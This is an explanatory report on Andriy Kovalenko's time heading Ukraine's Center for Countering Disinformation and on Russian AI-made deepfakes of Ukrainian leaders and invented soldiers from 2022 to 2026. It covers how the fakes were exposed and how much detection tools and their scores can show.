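# Andriy Kovalenko on Russian AI fakes of Ukrainian leaders and soldiers

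## Who Kovalenko is and what his office did

Andriy Kovalenko is a Ukrainian former journalist and army lieutenant who headed the Center for Countering Disinformation from January 2024 to September 2026. The centre is a working body of the National Security and Defense Council, through which Ukraine's president coordinates defence and security policy. Its staff look for hostile falsehoods, mostly Russian, and publish refutations. During his tenure, fake AI videos of Ukrainian officials and soldiers, once occasional, began to appear steadily, and exposing them became a regular part of the centre's work.

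Kovalenko graduated in sociology from Taras Shevchenko University in Kyiv in 2012. Ukrainian News Agency's *Zelenskyy appoints Kovalenko head of Center for Countering Disinformation at NSDC* dates his start in journalism to the end of 2010, while 24 Канал's *Настав час рухатися далі*, a news channel's report on his departure, has him joining the newspaper Segodnya in 2012. He then worked at the paper Komentari, edited the website of the television channel Espreso from late 2013 to 2015, and moved to the news site Depo.ua, where he was editor-in-chief in 2019–2020. After that he held communications jobs at the state fisheries agency and the state planning inspectorate, and ran the media side of a local election campaign for Servant of the People, President Volodymyr Zelensky's party. Both accounts describe him as an information technology expert and PR consultant, and neither lists any work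 in video forensics. Zelensky, whose party he had campaigned for, appointed him head of the center, and Kovalenko later denounced fakes of the president.

Zelensky appointed Kovalenko head of the centre by Decree No. 29 of 26 January 2024. On 17 September 2026, the media watchdog Detector Media reported, citing its sources, that he had submitted his resignation. The sources said he wanted to change the direction of his work, and they expected him to stay in the security sector (Бережна, 2026, *Андрій Коваленко йде з посади керівника Центру протидії дезінформації*). Zelensky released him by decree on 28 September. The council's notice (РНБО, *Анаїт Хоперія призначена виконувачкою обов’язків керівника Центру протидії дезінформації*) names Anait Khoperiya as acting head from 1 October. Khoperiya is a lawyer who joined the centre in June 2021, a few months after it opened, and had served as its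 deputy head.

Бережна (2026) reported in *Андрій Коваленко офіційно звільнився з ЦПД РНБО* that Kovalenko's farewell post spoke of "three years" at the centre. That figure appears to include his earlier job there, since he was head for only about two years and eight months. Ukrinform (2024), the state news agency, was already calling him the centre's deputy head on 3 January 2024, more than three weeks before the decree. The biographies don't say when he arrived, but three years would put it in the autumn of 2023. If so, he was probably on the staff, though not in charge, when the centre exposed the false Zaluzhny address that November.

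### The centre and its channels

Ukraine set up two bodies against disinformation in March 2021, and their names are easy to confuse. *How Ukraine fights Russian disinformation* (Kalenský and Osadchuk, 2024), which draws on 22 interviews with Ukrainian practitioners, places the Center for Countering Disinformation under the National Security and Defense Council and the Centre for Strategic Communications under the Ministry of Culture and Information Policy. Kovalenko ran the first but had no authority over the second, which is often called Spravdi and also exposes fakes.

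Polina Lysenko became the centre's first head in 2021. Interfax-Ukraine's *Polina Lysenko appointed head of Center for Countering Disinformation* (2021) reports that Andriy Yermak, the president's chief of staff, described the centre's job as analysing hybrid information threats and coordinating the response of state agencies and civil society. The centre cannot punish anyone and can at most refer a violation to the council. Lysenko went on leave that August, and her deputy Andrii Shapovalov ran the centre until Kovalenko's appointment.

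Much of the work never reaches the public. In December 2023 Shapovalov said that his analysts checked more than 150 foreign websites a day, along with over 100 YouTube channels and about 500 channels on Telegram, a messaging app that carries much of the war's news and rumour, and tracked 812 individual speakers. He named the security and defence sector, the ministries, the president's office and foreign partners as the main readers of the results, according to National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Oleksii Danilov* (2023). According to slides from the same year's press conference, Центр протидії дезінформації's *Пресконференція щодо підсумків роботи за 2023 рік Центру протидії дезінформації РНБО України*, an item that the monitoring team enters in its database passes automatically to a Telegram bot, which circulates it among the staff and warns senior officials of incidents that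 need special attention.

The centre's public work consists of short debunks, which state that an item is false and explain why. In May 2025 Kovalenko said it published on Telegram, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Viber, YouTube and its own website. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *To overcome the enemy's lies* (2025) reports that the centre had by then identified 21,335 "information threats" in a little over four years and had helped to get thousands of channels blocked. Kovalenko put the total media coverage of its material at more than 1.7 billion. These are the centre's own figures, and they measure activity and exposure, not how many people the debunks persuaded. The threat count includes falsehoods of every kind, whether or not they were made with AI.

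Speed was a principle at the centre before Kovalenko took over. One of its officials told Kalenský and Osadchuk that "any kind of communication is better than no communication at all". The two researchers found the same attitude across the Ukrainian organisations they studied, which also tolerated mistakes and several groups debunking the same story. They count this overlap as a strength because a finding is more reliable when several groups reach it, though this is less true if the groups repeat one another instead of checking separately. Speed has an obvious appeal in wartime, but critics have doubted whether a government office should be judging truth at all.

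### Kovalenko's words and the centre's

Alongside the official accounts, Kovalenko ran a personal Telegram channel, akovalenko1989. The centre's posts are institutional notices identifying false videos and their origins, but on his own channel he wrote as a commentator and covered much more than fakes. When Russian media reported in May 2024 that Vladimir Putin had made the former security council secretary Nikolai Patrushev an aide, Kovalenko called it a demotion and speculated about who now ran Russian operations against Ukraine. Another time he dismissed a rumour that the security service had planned to arrest the former commander-in-chief Valerii Zaluzhny in 2023. Apostrophe reported his complaint that a state figure has to deny such stories, which helps them spread. He kept the channel going after he left the job, as he had promised in his farewell post to do with his personal pages.

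Ukrainian newsrooms often fail to distinguish Kovalenko's statements from the centre's. The news agency UNN credited the Patrushev comment to the centre in its headline, but the article quoted Kovalenko's Telegram post. A reader who saw only the headline would mistake his opinion for the centre's finding.

From here on, "Kovalenko said" introduces only words that he spoke or wrote himself, and "the centre said" introduces what the centre published as an institution. Where somebody else exposed a fake, the credit goes to them. In early February 2024, during Kovalenko's second week as head, Russian Telegram channels circulated a fake video in which Zaluzhny, then still commander-in-chief, urged troops to march on Kyiv and seize power. The exposure that RBC-Ukraine reported came from the Centre for Strategic Communications, although people associate this kind of work with Kovalenko's office.

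### Deepfakes, generated clips and staged scenes

That February video is a deepfake, meaning video or audio altered or made with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The forgers took a genuine address that Zaluzhny gave for Armed Forces Day on 6 December 2023, changed the colours, blurred the background and used AI to make him appear to call for a coup.

A fully generated video has no such original. An AI model produces the whole clip from a text or image prompt, and the person on screen often does not exist. Clips about a supposed blackout in Ukraine, which circulated in late 2023, are probably of this kind, since RBC-Ukraine's *Russians spreading deepfakes with Ukraine's top officials* describes them as entire stories that Russians created with AI.

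A staged video is a real recording, made without AI, of people acting a false role. For example, a man who has never served might put on a Ukrainian uniform and record himself on a phone reading a call to surrender.

It can be harder to tell how a clip was made than to tell that it is false. The centre exposed a clip, made to look like a report by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, that featured a deputy defence minister called Dmytro Marushchak. Ukraine has no such official, as Litnarovych reported in *Ukraine Exposes Russian Disinformation*. But an actor can play an invented official about as easily as a model can generate one, so his non-existence does not show how the clip was made.

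Officials and scholars also use "deepfake" more broadly than the definition above. The Ukrainian armed forces have explained it as video that neural networks create. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, define it as media generated with deep learning, the technique behind current AI. Both definitions include fully generated clips. The centre itself applied the label to an appeal by supposed territorial defence soldiers to overthrow the constitutional order, a case that UNN's *russian deepfake* describes. If those soldiers did not depict real people, "fully generated" would be the better term. The distinction matters for checking because a real general can deny a speech and someone may find the recording that the forgers started from, while neither check is possible for an invented soldier.

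### The Zelensky surrender video, March 2022

Ukrainians were warned before the war's first famous deepfake appeared. On 2 March 2022, a week into the full-scale invasion, the Centre for Strategic Communications wrote on Facebook that people might see Zelensky announce a surrender on television, and that the footage would be made with machine learning. The fact-checking site Mimikama reproduced the text. Military intelligence had also issued a warning, according to NPR (2022).

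The fake appeared on 16 March. Hackers got into the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24 and the website of Segodnya, the paper where Kovalenko had once worked. They used the ticker to tell viewers that Zelensky had tried to take Donbas, failed and fled Kyiv, and that they should stop fighting. A video of about a minute appeared to show him telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. *Russian War Report* (2022), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), traced the file to a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel. According to its metadata, the file was created two hours before it was uploaded. The same messages then spread on VKontakte, the Russian social network.

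Ukraine 24 and Zelensky exposed the deepfake themselves, nearly two years before Kovalenko took over the centre. The channel posted that enemy hackers had broken in and that the message was fake. Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) reproduces the post. Zelensky filmed a short reply calling it a childish provocation. Meta, the owner of Facebook, removed the video from its platforms.

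There is evidence besides Kyiv's word that the video was fake. Fact-checkers whose work 13News Now published ran a reverse image search and found that the motionless background exactly matched a photograph of Zelensky's press conference on 24 February. The figure in front of it was too tall and too broad in the shoulders. NPR reported at the time that no one yet knew who had made the video, and two years later DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) attributed it only to "pro-Russian actors".

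Pro-Kremlin Telegram channels soon admitted that the video was fake, but boasted that it had made some Ukrainian troops surrender anyway. The channels had an interest in saying so, and their claim fits poorly with the account of Roman Osadchuk of DFRLab, who said Ukrainians ridiculed the picture and the sound. In *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake* (Hetzner and Kahn, 2022), John Scott-Railton, who studies malware and disinformation at the Citizen Lab, attributed the video's failure to poor workmanship and a fast denial, and warned against assuming that later attempts would be as bad.

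### The false Zaluzhny address, November 2023

The next big case exploited rumours in early November 2023 that Zelensky meant to dismiss Zaluzhny. On 7 November, Volodymyr Ariev, a member of parliament, claimed on Facebook to have inside knowledge of such discussions. Detector Media reported that pro-Russian Telegram channels quickly picked up the claim. A deepfake video then appeared in which Zaluzhny seemed to blame the president for a failed counterattack and the loss of half a million soldiers in it. According to Myth Detector's *A DEEPFAKE Video Was Used to Announce Zaluzhnyi’s Ouster*, he called on people in the video to take to the streets, take up arms and resist the government's illegal decisions.

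This time the centre itself exposed the video, on 8 November, while Shapovalov was still acting head. It said that the video was a deepfake, that Zaluzhny had made no such statement and that the Telegram channel Radio Trukha had posted the video first. It also said that Russian propagandists spread such fakes to cause panic and suggest a clash between government and army, and that it had predicted such operations the day before.

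The tracing deserves more trust than the accusation because others can check which post came first. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking project, pointed out that Radio Trukha's own description mentions humorous content, so the first upload may have been a crude joke, a deliberate operation or something in between. Myth Detector calls Radio Trukha a Russian channel that often carries disinformation and fake videos. That makes malice more likely, but it does not show that anyone in the Russian state ordered the clip. Pro-Russian channels could exploit the clip even if it began as a joke.

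On 9 November, Andrii Yusov, a spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence, said another deepfake of Zaluzhny was meant to demoralise Ukrainian society, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Deepfakes with Ukraine's army chief* (2023). DFRLab later counted three videos that pro-Kremlin sources made that month.

The armed forces' Strategic Communications Department also issued a public warning that November. It said Russians had begun to share deepfakes more often, usually of officials or commanders who seemed to call on Ukrainians to fight each other, and insisted that the country's leadership was united. It advised people to check whether an official source had published a video and not to share it if none had.

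This advice is sound for fakes of generals, and it requires no software. It is less useful when hackers have taken over a trusted channel, as they had with Ukraine 24 the year before. It is almost no help with a clip of an unknown soldier in a trench, because he has no official page to check.

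## What the fakes showed and claimed

A fake of a known person relies on that person's authority. A call to march on Kyiv matters if the commander-in-chief makes it, but hardly at all if a stranger does. An invented soldier has no authority, so the forger makes him resemble people the viewer knows. Ian Garner of the Pilecki Institute, a specialist in Russian propaganda, told the news agency AFP that the message to Ukrainians is "this is somebody just like you, it could be your brother, your father". Prothom Alo reprinted the agency's report in *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war*.

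A general can deny a fake of himself, but nobody can speak for an invented soldier. The Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian investigative group, calls such characters "no-names" because AI can produce a face but no identity that anyone could check, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building fake Ukrainians* (2026). Debunkers can examine only the video and the soldier's claims. Reports from the front can refute a claim that Russian troops have encircled a town, but there is little to refute when the soldier says that he is exhausted and that politicians are stealing. Plenty of real soldiers might say the same, so proving that he is synthetic does not make the complaint false.

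### Fakes of known people

In 2024 Russian media reported that a missile strike had killed Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Ukrainian military intelligence. They then claimed instead that Russian forces had captured him and that there was video. Kyiv Post reported that the footage came from a fake of the previous autumn, whose makers had used AI to put Budanov's face on a computer-generated body. Andrii Yusov, the military intelligence spokesman, told the paper that Budanov was at work, in the office where he and his wife had lived since the start of the full-scale invasion. Yusov's word alone would be weak evidence, since an intelligence service would be unlikely to rush to announce its own chief's capture, but the recycled footage counts against the Russian story even if Yusov is not trusted.

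In the Budanov video, the forgers used his face as proof of an event, but more often they make a known person say something damaging. In a clip that probably dates from 2025, two men who look like Andriy Yermak, then the president's chief of staff, and Oleksandr Syrskyi, Zaluzhny's successor as commander-in-chief, discuss American weapons. They complain that the US senator Lindsey Graham takes kickbacks from Ukraine but still cannot get them bigger deliveries, which would bring them more profit.

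Ukrinform's *Deepfake from Turkey* names the Turkish outlet Aydinlik as the source, and Russian media, Telegram channels and bots on X as the distributors. The forgers took some of the footage from genuine reports Syrskyi had delivered a year earlier and replaced the sound. Ukrinform debunked the fake itself and did not cite the centre. It calls Aydinlik a pro-Russian propaganda outlet and points to its owner's ties with the Russian ultranationalist Alexander Dugin. Those ties make the outlet a plausible channel for a Russian fake, but they do not identify the maker. The intended audience is also unclear, because the story is about American aid but the two men speak Russian, which suits viewers in Russia and Ukraine better than American voters.

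In the spring of 2026 the centre itself exposed a fake video in which a sign language interpreter, on air beside Zelensky during one of his statements, appeared to hold up a sign that read "You are being lied to". The centre said that the forgers had taken a real broadcast by the television channel Kyiv24, changed the interpreter's movements completely and added the sign. UNN's *Russians faked a video of a sign language interpreter during Zelenskyy's speech* (2026) reports that the channel also denied the video was authentic. The forgers left the president's words unchanged and made the accusation come from someone who seemed to be part of his own broadcast. The centre called this an attempt to create "an illusion of internal resistance". Few viewers could name the interpreter, but the clip is still easy to refute because the channel has the original recording.

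In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes in which two Ukrainian lawmakers appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, found that the clips had collected about 130,000 views within two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). Detector Media had described an earlier deepfake in which the former official Rostyslav Shurma seemed to recommend peace on Putin's terms, and read it as an attempt to show that even insiders were ready to give up. Lawmakers and former officials are convenient subjects for such fakes because they are important enough for their surrender to matter, but most viewers don't know their voices as well as Zelensky's.

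Ukrinform's *Russian fake news* describes other fake videos, shared on Telegram, Facebook, X and Instagram, in which Ruslan Stefanchuk, the speaker of parliament, seems to announce that only families with men in the armed forces will get heating. He supposedly adds that the wives of "draft dodgers" can get their warmth from their husbands. A false policy announcement can cause trouble even, or perhaps especially, among people who dislike the politician. It is also one of the easiest fakes to disprove, because people can check whether parliament adopted such a rule.

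The forgers began exploiting official denials early. A few days after the first false Zaluzhny address of November 2023, a second fake appeared in which the general appeared to complain that the media had, "as expected", called his first statement a deepfake and Russian propaganda. Anyone who believed the second video would take the official denial as further evidence of a cover-up. A written statement from a press office would then do little to persuade them, though Zaluzhny could still appear in person.

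Kovalenko issued few, if any, warnings about fakes of leaders under his own name. Military intelligence responded on Budanov's behalf, Ukrinform exposed the Yermak and Syrskyi clip, the centre exposed the interpreter video in its own name, not his, and NewsGuard counted the views of the lawmakers' deepfakes.

### False accounts in Syrskyi's name

Fake social media accounts can impersonate a general without a deepfake. After Syrskyi replaced Zaluzhny in February 2024, the centre and the cyber department of the Security Service of Ukraine reported a network of false Syrskyi accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and Telegram. Online.UA's *Russia's secret services created fake accounts of Syrskyi to discredit him* relays their claim that Russian special services ran the network and used it to spread falsehoods about the front and Syrskyi to influence servicemen.

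A false account has advantages over a video because its owner can post every day, react to the news and write private messages, and readers have no lips or voice to examine. Software that detects synthetic video doesn't work on plain text posted under a stolen name. But the centre recommended checking the commander's official page, as the armed forces had done in response to the Zaluzhny deepfakes. This works against both kinds of fake because Syrskyi is a real person with an official page.

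### From birthday pictures to talking soldiers

Most of the invented soldiers of 2024 did not speak. In late September the centre warned about AI-generated pictures of supposed Ukrainian servicemen circulating on Ukrainian social media, with requests to congratulate them on a birthday or a wedding. Similar posts showed rescued animals, children and old people. Ukrinform's *Watchdog warns Ukrainians of social media posts with AI-generated images of soldiers* reports the centre's explanation that bots share the pictures, thousands of real users react, and the reactions push the page up in other people's feeds. The page's owner gains a large and rather uncritical audience, to which he can later show propaganda or links to fraudulent petitions.

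The pictures made no political claim, and the centre said only that Russia could use such pages in an information war. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Soldier Images Used in Russian Disinformation Campaigns Against Ukraine* (2024), a summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, reports instead that Ukrainian authorities warned the posts were part of such a campaign. Ordinary scammers seeking clicks would post the same birthday pictures, so the images alone are poor evidence of a Russian operation.

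By 2025 the fakes showed soldiers talking. Olenin, who works for Ukrinform, described in *Russian propaganda spreads deepfake on TikTok about 'friendly fire'* a video of a supposedly wounded Ukrainian serviceman. A voice off camera says that friendly fire has killed three men and wounded one. At the end a man in uniform asks how anyone can fight without coordination, and adds, "Listen and think". Olenin traced the clip to a TikTok account called genic281, where three of the five videos showed signs of deepfake technology. The account later deleted the "friendly fire" video, but Russian media, Telegram channels and bots on X had already spread it.

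According to Olenin, Russians acted out the scene and then replaced the speaker's face with a synthetic one. This method lets the forger use real mud, movement and uniforms while keeping the actor anonymous. The message was aimed at Ukrainians who might join the army, and Olenin thought it was meant to disrupt mobilisation. He mentions neither the centre nor Kovalenko in his article.

Some fakes named a real unit. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads deepfake claiming Ukrainian troops withdrew from Kursk region* describes a video that spread from TikTok to Russian Telegram channels. In it, supposed soldiers of the 22nd Separate Mechanized Brigade accused the territorial defence forces of abandoning positions and so increasing the brigade's losses. Naming a brigade makes the story more believable, but it also lets the real brigade contradict it with authority. After the territorial defence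 coup appeal, UNN reported that the 117th Brigade said the men on screen had never had anything to do with its 153rd battalion. Most later fakes that the centre described did not name a unit.

### Pokrovsk and Kupiansk, autumn 2025

In early November 2025, as Russian troops closed in on Pokrovsk, a logistics hub in the Donetsk region, videos of Ukrainian soldiers surrendering there in large numbers spread on TikTok. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Spread Disinformation About Ukrainian Military Surrender* (2025) dates the episode to 4 November. The centre said that the videos were AI-made and that the accounts behind them looked like a coordinated network. Because most of the captions were in foreign languages, it concluded that the main audience was abroad. It said the videos were meant to convince foreigners that Ukraine was losing and that aid was pointless, and to make Ukrainians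 who saw them imagine a catastrophe at the front. UNN's *A wave of fake AI videos about Ukrainian soldiers 'surrendering' is spreading* reports the warning, in which the centre also called Russia's attempts to take the city unsuccessful.

AFP independently investigated the same wave and confirmed much of this. It found dozens of AI-generated videos, with millions of views between them, in which Ukrainian soldiers handed over their weapons or wept on the way to the front. Some bore the logo of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Others used the faces of real Russian streamers, including the exiled YouTuber Alexei Gubanov, who said in his own video, "Obviously it's not me". So even an "invented" soldier's face may belong to a real person who can deny being him, though viewers of the clip had little chance of knowing who that person was.

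TikTok told AFP that it had deleted the accounts that seemed to be responsible, one of which had already collected more than 300,000 likes and several million views. Copies survived on Instagram, Telegram, Facebook and X, where AFP found them in posts in six languages, including Polish, French and Greek. A Serbian tabloid and a Russian weekly's website also carried them. The range of languages supports the centre's view that the campaign was aimed largely at foreigners, but it does not establish who ran it. AFP referred to pro-Russian accounts, and OpenAI told the agency that it had investigated but gave no details.

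The videos were false, but a mass surrender was believable that month because the city's defenders really were in trouble. AFP cited maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, which showed Russian forces approaching from two sides. Carole Grimaud of Aix-Marseille University told the agency that there is always some event to build false information on.

A series of TikTok clips that autumn used a similar method to spread claims about Kupiansk, a town in the Kharkiv region. AI-generated "Ukrainian soldiers" spoke of a "critical situation" and said that Russian troops had completely surrounded the town. The centre replied that heavy fighting continued but that the town was not completely surrounded, according to Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreading fake TikTok videos about 'encirclement of Kupiansk'*. It said the campaign was an attempt to demoralise Ukrainians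 and gave no view counts.

Invented civilians also appeared in TikTok "street polls", answering questions about the war, mobilisation and peace talks. Ukrinform's *Russia spreading fake TikTok videos to promote narrative* quotes the centre as saying that the clips shared one visual style and that every respondent was pessimistic. Showing many pessimistic people in a row makes their views look like public opinion.

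### Shortages, ridicule and false witnesses in 2026

On 19 January 2026 the centre described a continuing wave of AI-generated videos in which soldiers complained about shortages of food and equipment. Kohanets (2026), in *Ukraine Warns AI Fake "Soldier Videos" Flood Social Media*, adds that the clips exploited anxiety about power cuts and presented further resistance as futile. They were aimed at Ukrainians in general, and the centre said only that they appeared on "social media", without naming a platform or giving view counts. It had already published an analytical report on AI videos targeting the armed forces in late November. Pryamyi reported that the centre also repeatedly recorded fakes in which servicemen gave "testimony" about disease in the army. Such claims are harder to refute than claims of an encirclement, because some unit will always be short of something or have sick soldiers.

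That winter the centre also warned of a wave of videos that made little attempt at realism. They deliberately depicted members of parliament, police officers and soldiers as grotesquely fat. Ukrinform's *CCD warns of new wave of AI propaganda videos on social media* reports the centre's view that the satire served to divide Ukrainian society. Debunking does little against a caricature, because viewers can know that the fat officer is a cartoon and still come away with the idea that officers eat while privates starve.

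In the spring the figures became more respectable. The Ukrainian outlet Hromadske, working with Molfar and the analytics firm LetsData, examined three successful clips, and Euromaidan Press summarised the results:

| Date (2026) | Platform | Invented speaker | Claim | Views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | TikTok | Soldier | Zelensky will not stop the war until "no one is left" | 425,000 |
| 1 May | TikTok | Rabbi | Draft dodgers should lose their citizenship; Ukraine belongs to "us, real Ukrainians" | 557,000 |
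| 7 May | Facebook | Soldier, two years away from home | Soldiers sacrifice themselves while "they" build a third house on the French Riviera | Over 915,000 |

LetsData calls such characters "synthetic authoritative figures". A soldier has earned the right to complain and a rabbi speaks for a community, so each character carries more weight than an anonymous post with the same words. Ukrainians might also take the rabbi clip as proof of Jewish arrogance, and Russians could cite the angry reactions to it as proof of Ukrainian antisemitism.

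According to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos of Polish Soldiers Used in Disinformation Campaign* (2026), similar videos in July 2026 showed AI-generated Polish soldiers criticising Ukraine, the European Union and their own government. It reports that both the centre and NASK, a Polish state research institute for digital security, linked the videos to a Russian campaign. NASK's agreement adds some support to this attribution because the institute answers to a different government from the centre, though Poland is hardly neutral on Russia.

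Russian soldiers also appeared in altered footage. ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) counted at least 35 suspected AI-altered videos of flag-raisings between June and August. In one, posted on 27 July, a soldier hoists a flag on the edge of Bilyi Kolodyaz in the Kharkiv region. The soldier's identity doesn't matter in such a video because the flag is meant to show that Russia holds the village, a claim observers can check against other evidence from the front.

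The centre was still documenting AI videos against Ukraine's leadership and armed forces at the end of Kovalenko's tenure. Its weekly bulletin for 8–14 August 2026, signed by department head Kyrylo Viktorov, lists them last among six main threats and adds that some stirred up xenophobia. The other five concerned subjects such as Russian strikes, fuel shortages and resistance to mobilisation.

### How many people watched

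Where view counts exist, fakes of invented soldiers drew more views than fakes of real leaders. One Facebook clip of an invented soldier drew about seven times as many views as the two lawmakers' deepfakes combined, and a single X post of a sobbing 23-year-old conscript reached at least 1.8 million, by DW's count. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that the fake conscript, created in 2025, was circulating again in August 2026.

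The comparison is rough, however, because investigators pick clips that have already gone viral and because the platforms differ. The lawmakers' videos circulated on Telegram, where posts mostly reach a channel's followers, while TikTok and Facebook show popular clips to strangers. The published debunks give no audience figures for the Budanov, Graham and interpreter fakes or for the "friendly fire" and Kupiansk clips.

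View counts are also a poor measure of a video's audience. Molfar describes how operators "warm" a new video in its first hours with hundreds of views, likes and near-identical comments from empty or stolen accounts, so that the platform will recommend it. Some part of every total is therefore artificial. Most of the captions on the Pokrovsk videos were in foreign languages, so the videos' millions of views are weak evidence of how many Ukrainians saw them.

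Larger totals cover more than AI content. Korabelov.info's *"Draft-dodgers" and "people-hunters"* (2026) reports on a monitoring project that submitted at least 159 channels and pages for blocking after a study of posts about mobilisation and related topics in February and March 2026. Platforms had removed or blocked 29 pages and three posts by the time the study appeared. The blocked resources had a combined audience of more than 960,000 users and over 138.3 million views, but bot farms and paid authors produced part of the hostile material alongside AI.

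Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare* reports that Sensity AI, a deepfake detection company, identified more than 1,000 synthetic videos, an estimate the centre passed on. The videos had different themes for different audiences, and those for soldiers focused on the futility of resistance. At that volume, a debunker who handles one clip at a time will always be late. Molfar calls the delay "structural" because a generated lie spreads in seconds, while a refutation takes hours or days. Zelensky could answer his own deepfake almost at once in 2022, but when the soldier in a video is invented, someone has to examine the file before it can be refuted.

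## How the fakes were detected and what detection proves

The centre's debunks usually list flaws that a careful viewer could find unaided. Interfax-Ukraine's *Info about 'Azov fighters' who allegedly complain about command* (2025) reports that, in a video of supposed Azov fighters, the centre noted unnatural pauses, swallowed words, a "glassy" look and men who blinked too rarely or too often. On 17 November 2025 it described flickering facial contours, unnatural shadows, strange lip movements and a monotonous voice in another wave of soldier clips. According to Espreso's *Russia deploys AI-generated Ukrainian soldiers to fake frontline 'collapse'* (2025), the centre also said that "special software" had confirmed the use of AI. Outsiders cannot repeat that test unless the centre names the software.

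Each of these flaws is weak evidence on its own. Phones and messaging apps compress video until faces flicker, and an exhausted man may well stare and speak in a flat voice. Forgers can also use poor video quality to hide their mistakes. Ukrinform suspected that this was done in the clip about the 22nd Brigade. DFRLab describes a Zoom call in which hackers posed as former president Petro Poroshenko to speak with members of the International Legion, and the faults in his picture were blamed on a supposed "poor connection".

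In the clips about Kupiansk, the "soldiers" stressed the second syllable of the town's name instead of the first, according to a debunk by the centre quoted in Detector Media's *Russian propaganda has flooded TikTok with AI fakes*. Ukrainian spelling does not mark stress, so speech software can get it wrong. Soldiers who had fought in the town would know how to say its name, but an actor from elsewhere might make the same mistake.

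Other evidence comes from outside the video itself. In December 2023 a man claiming to belong to the 119th Territorial Defence Brigade said that his unit was abandoning its positions near Bilohorivka. StopFake's *Video fake* traced the clip to a TikTok account whose earlier posts all dated from October, and quoted the brigade's statement that he did not serve there. Neither check needed detection software. But a brigade has an obvious motive to disown a man who accuses it of running away, and a new or nearly empty account may belong to a real soldier who is afraid of his commander.

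The visual and vocal signs of a fake lose the most value as video models improve. Each generation makes blinking, shadows and lip movements more realistic, and a forger can correct the stress in "Kupiansk" once the centre has pointed out the mistake. He can also crop out a generator's watermark or use a model that adds none. Readers who have learned to look for unnatural blinking may trust a fake in which the person blinks normally. Account histories and denials by units remain useful, but they show that someone is lying about his identity, which doesn't require AI.

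### The crying conscript

In early November 2025, a clip of a young man sobbing in a military vehicle spread in a dozen languages. He says he is 23, has been mobilised and is on his way to Chasiv Yar, a town in the Donetsk region. The centre called the clip a deepfake and said the face belonged to a Russian citizen. It gave no further details, according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI soldiers*.

A facial recognition search led DW's reporters to Vladimir Ivanov, a streamer from St Petersburg who calls himself Kussia88. They also noticed that the helmet fitted badly and did not match standard Ukrainian equipment. Ivanov did not answer their questions, and on Telegram he responded only with sarcasm to suggestions that he was involved, so it is not known whether he had any part in the clip.

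The Kyiv Independent ran the clip through Hive Moderation, a commercial detection tool, and reported that Sora had generated both the picture and the sound. Full Fact's *Fake video of Ukrainian soldier crying circulates online* adds evidence that readers can check for themselves. The camouflage pattern on the man's sleeve changes as he raises his hands to his face, and a flat black button on his helmet develops a sharp edge. These changes are better signs of a fake than a glassy stare, which exhaustion can also cause.

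The Sora watermark is only indirect evidence about the conscript clip. DW and Full Fact describe it on other clips from @fantomoko, the TikTok account that apparently posted the clip first and also showed a soldier who seemed to cry blood. The watermark therefore shows that whoever ran the account was posting Sora videos, which makes it likely that the conscript clip was one too. The Hive result and the changing button are evidence about the clip itself.

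The man gives his age as 23. Ukraine lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25 in April 2024 and has never lowered it to 23, as both DW and the Kyiv Independent pointed out. This contradicts the story that the state is drafting men of 23, although it doesn't rule out that a recruitment office broke the law. His stated age also doesn't show whether AI made the video, since a real man can lie about his age.

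The centre was right about the clip, as far as anyone has been able to check, but outsiders supplied most of the evidence a sceptical reader could use. The centre's word "deepfake" also fits this clip better than it fits most videos of invented soldiers, because the face belonged to a real person, even though Sora seems to have made the whole scene.

### What a detector score means

Some debunks include scores from detection programs. In *Russian propaganda spreads deepfake claiming Ukraine 'mobilizes' men with mental disorders*, Olenin examined a clip of a supposed soldier whom voices off camera seem to mock, using DeepFake-o-meter, an online service that runs a file through several such programs. AltFreezing, which looks for inconsistencies between pixels, rated the video 89.8% likely to be fake, and DSP-FWA, which specialises in altered faces, rated it 91.6%. A third program rated the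 soundtrack 99.9% likely to be fake.

These figures are outputs of programs trained on known fakes and genuine recordings, though Olenin presents them as the probability that the video is a forgery. A score of 89.8% would mean a nine-in-ten chance of forgery only if about nine in ten similar clips with that score turned out to be fake. A program that performs well on clean studio footage may do much worse on a dark trench video that several apps have compressed.

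The result also depends on how common fakes are among the clips tested. The error rates in the following example are invented. Suppose that a detector flags 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips, and that someone tests 1,000 clips.

| Fakes among the 1,000 clips | Fakes flagged | Genuine clips flagged | Share of flagged clips that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
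| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. If p is the share of fakes among the clips, the chance that a flagged clip is fake is 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)). A fact-checker who tests only clips from two-day-old anonymous accounts is probably near the top row. The fake in Olenin's case came from such an account, which also had four neutral videos. A platform that scans everything soldiers upload would be much nearer the bottom row.

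A second program helps if it makes different mistakes. In the middle row, two independent detectors with these error rates would both flag 81 fakes and nine genuine clips, bringing the share of fakes among the flagged clips back up to 90%. But programs that analyse the same compressed pixels can make the same mistakes, so the 89.8% and 91.6% results are weaker evidence than two independent findings.

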